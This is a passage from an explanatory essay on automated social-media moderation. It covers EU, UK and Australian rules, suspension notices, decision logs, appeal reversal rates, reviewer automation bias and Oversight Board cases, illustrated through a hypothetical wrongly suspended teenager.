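The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would abandon the article's current structure, a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) then welcomed an early compromise text among the member states that appeared to drop the change. The member states settled their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with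 the European Parliament had not yet started the next day, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 has required services to protect children from harmful content, including bullying, since July 2025. Services must also have a complaints procedure that children can use and that covers users suspended over content the service considered illegal or harmful to children. The Act doesn't require a human to decide complaints. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more automated decisions than Britain's former version of Article 22 did, but keeps the rights to object, to obtain human intervention and to contest the result.

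Australia's Online Safety Act of 2021 created a complaints scheme specifically for children who are cyberbullied. It covers material that is probably meant to affect a particular child and that seriously threatens, intimidates, harasses or humiliates them. The child or a parent first complains to the platform. If the material is still online after 48 hours, a public regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can order the platform to remove it within 24 hours. The Commissioner can also order the person who posted it to delete it, stop the bullying and apologise.

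This scheme gives Lena better recourse than the European rules on suspensions do when a platform ignores her. The canteen clips might qualify under it. "Saved you a seat!" would be a harder case unless the Commissioner considered the three weeks before it. The scheme offers little to someone a platform has wrongly suspended. Since December 2025, Australian law has required the major social networks to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts, so a fifteen-year-old there should not have an account on one of them that could be suspended.

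### What the notice has to say

If Lena lives in the European Union, her notice must contain:

- the penalty, its duration and where it applies
- the facts behind it, here her reply and the date, and whether the case began with user reports
- the rule she is supposed to have broken and why her reply breaks it
- whether a program found her reply and what part automation had in the decision
- how to complain, and her options outside the platform

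The notice should also state that no person has looked at the case yet, what would have led to a milder penalty, and whether the agent was exploring. The user needs to be able to open it while locked out. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a decision by the body that Meta set up to review its moderation, makes the same demand for permanently disabled accounts.

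Real notices can be much less informative. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) retells Canadian news reports about Jasmine Ault, a Toronto woman who lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile in September. Meta told her the account "doesn't follow our rules" without naming the rule. Meta closed her appeal within minutes and barred her from appealing again. She could reach only chatbots. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires a means of contact that doesn't rely solely on automated tools.

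A full notice can reveal who complained, just as a warning can. If the agent had suspended Jonas after a report from Lena, the platform would normally have to withhold her name, but it would also have to tell him what he posted and that a report prompted the decision. A vaguer notice would make it harder for an innocent user to defend himself. Before sending the notice, the platform can reduce the danger to Lena by telling her what Jonas will learn and by stopping him and his friends from contacting her.

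If the platform takes ten days to uphold Lena's complaint, she will already have served 71% of her suspension. The platform could postpone the suspension until someone has reviewed it, unless the case involves a threat or other urgent danger. Some bullies would appeal just to gain a few days, so the platform should keep their comments away from the target in the meantime.

### What the reviewer sees and what the platform logs

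A reviewer can assess the agent's decision only if the platform recorded it at the time. A log for Lena might contain the following.

| Entry | Invented record | What it lets a reviewer check |
|---|---|---|
| Policy version and reward weights | Version 212, $w = 1$ | Whether the same policy gives the same result again |
| State | Lena's reply, eleven reports, no earlier violations | What the agent had no information about |
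| Options | No action, warning, restriction, suspension | Whether a milder penalty was available |
| Predicted outcomes | Probability of bullying 0.84, with the expected losses above | How close the decision was |
| Chance of each action | Suspension 0.95, restriction 0.05 | Whether chance played a part |
| Exploratory action | No | Whether the penalty was harsher than the agent's best estimate supported |
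| People involved | None before the suspension | Whether the notice describes human involvement correctly |
| Complaint and result | Open | Whether the correction reaches the training data |

The platform will also need the recorded chances when it evaluates a new policy from its logs.

The log alone would make Lena's suspension look correct, since it has the lowest expected loss, 4.0. But the state is wrong because it contains none of Jonas's comments. The reviewer needs to see the whole exchange, including who liked what and how the reporters know each other. If the reviewer then puts the probability that Lena is a bully at 0.1, the expected loss is 18.1 for the suspension and 1.0 for doing nothing. The reviewer should also read Lena's explanation, which may be the only information anyone has about the lunch table.

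Old policies take little space to store for a system like PRO, whose Instagram version consisted of 27 simple formulas. Language models take far more, but the platform can store each version once and record its number with every decision. It also has to save the exact instructions and randomness settings, because the same model can give different answers to the same case.

The log contains a teenager's messages and a guess that she may be a bully, so the platform shouldn't keep it indefinitely. Lena has six months to complain, and a complicated dispute before an outside body can take up to six more. Keeping the log for about a year, or longer if a case is still open, would cover most disputes. Only reviewers and auditors should have access to it, and the 0.84 score should not count against Lena after a successful appeal.

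### Do appeals correct mistakes?

The evidence on appeals is thin and comes mostly from people with a grievance. The Oversight Board received more than 750 eligible comments on its first case about a disabled account. Most were from users who didn't understand why they had lost their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said they couldn't appeal, or that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board calls these reports anecdotal, and people who won a quick appeal had little reason to write. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, also reports that users can often appeal only to more AI.

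Outside review changes some results. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 17 of the 40 removals for bullying or harassment that it reviewed. Even if those 40 had been a random sample of similar disputes, the overturn rate for all such disputes could be anywhere from about 27% to 58%.

A platform's own reversal rate can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose a platform suspends 1,000 accounts, 100 of them wrongly. Of the wrongly suspended users, 40 appeal, as do 90 of the 900 correctly suspended users. Reviewers never reverse a correct suspension, but some mostly accept the agent's decision.

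| | Attentive reviewers | Deferential reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 130 | 130 |
| Wrongful suspensions reversed | 36 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Reversal rate | 28% | 8% |
| Innocent users still suspended | 64 | 90 |

The 8% looks better in a transparency report, although more innocent people remain suspended. Even with attentive reviewers, 64 innocent people remain suspended, and 60 of them never appealed, so the platform still needs the random reviews suggested earlier.

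Experiments in medicine suggest that such deference is a serious risk. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Moderators do different work and usually have much less time per case, so the effect could be quite different for them.

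A platform can measure how much its reviewers defer to the agent. It could take 400 old cases that specialists have found to be wrongful suspensions, and show reviewers the agent's verdict for half of them and hide it for the rest. If reviewers catch 70% of the mistakes without the verdict and 40% with it, seeing the verdict lowers the catch rate by about 30 percentage points, give or take nine. The obvious remedy is to have reviewers read the exchange and record their own judgement before they see the agent's.

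The Oversight Board writes that an appeal isn't effective if the same automated process reviews the same inputs. A different model that also gets Lena's explanation and Jonas's comments might well find the mistake, but European law would still require qualified staff to supervise its decision.

### Speed, scale and human judgement

Civil liberties groups mostly accept that automation will stay. York and McSherry (2026) wrote *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. They acknowledge that automation can spare moderators from disturbing material and might become more precise with time. But they object that automated systems have become central to how platforms enforce their rules while many of the safeguards people have demanded for years are still missing.

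The second part of EFF's series, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), recommends that automated tools help human moderators instead of replacing them, and that humans promptly decide every appeal. EFF also recommends that companies disclose when they use automation and audit it for bias, and that lawmakers not pass laws that effectively force platforms to automate. A very short removal deadline could have that effect, because a platform may be unable to meet it with human moderators alone.

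Groups that represent targets of abuse worry more about what platforms leave up. CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that works against online antisemitism, told the Oversight Board that language models could help platforms enforce their rules at scale and free people for complex cases. It also complained that platforms enforce their rules inconsistently against accounts with large followings. According to The Jerusalem Post's *CyberWell publishes guidelines to ensure AI safety standards, combat hate*, the group found that filters miss hateful comments because they analyse each comment without the post it responds to.

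Platforms defend automated enforcement by pointing to its scale. In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It said the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the old ones covered about 80 languages. In early tests, they detected twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta promised that people would keep a key role in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts, but it made no such promise for shorter penalties or removed posts.

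These positions conflict less over appeals against suspensions than over the first decision. In the earlier example of a network with a million messages a day, the recogniser flags 14,450 of them. At ten minutes each, reading these in context would take about 300 people working eight-hour days. If the same network suspended 1,000 accounts a day and 130 users appealed, three people could handle the appeals at the same rate. The volume of messages is a good reason to let a program hide the canteen clips within seconds, but it is a weak reason to deny Lena a human reviewer. Large platforms would need many more reviewers, but they also have more revenue.

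### The Oversight Board's cases and inquiry

The Oversight Board's decision of 4 June 2026 concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, whose owner had posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed with Meta that this justified a permanent ban. But Meta had reviewed the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, so a target without such contacts would have had no recourse. Even then, Meta missed the threats the first time.

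The Board also found the penalties badly graduated. Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but each restriction only stopped the owner from broadcasting live. Instagram has no temporary suspensions, so the next step was a permanent ban. The Board suggested a temporary read-only mode, in which users can't post, as a penalty that would fit the offence better. It also found that Meta listed a 30-day block on creating content after five strikes on one page and after ten on another, a contradiction that makes even written rules hard to check.

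Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued principles for the whole industry and no formal recommendations to Meta. It wants platforms to let users explain an appeal in writing, prioritise human review in borderline cases, and report how many accounts they disable and under which rules. SMEX reads the decision as mainly about transparency and due process, and less about the particular account.

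The Oversight Board's work on language models began after Meta's announcement in March. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better explanations, but warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They asked for regular audits and independent oversight.

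*Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) describes an inquiry that the Oversight Board opened on 1 October. The Board asked for public comments on how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, and how to explain and audit the decisions. It has early, confidential access to Meta's new system, which few outsiders can examine. The Board's report will offer guidance to all companies but had not appeared by early December.

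The Oversight Board has since taken a second case on a disabled account. *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), published on 2 December, concerns an Instagram user with a racial slur in the account name and Romanian fascist leaders in the profile picture. Two users reported the account, and a human reviewer found that the picture broke Meta's rules. The Board is still collecting comments and has not decided the case.

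Meta itself referred both cases to the Board. The Board's charter doesn't allow it to hear appeals from people who have lost their accounts, so if Meta had suspended Lena's account, she would have needed to take her case to a European dispute body or a court.
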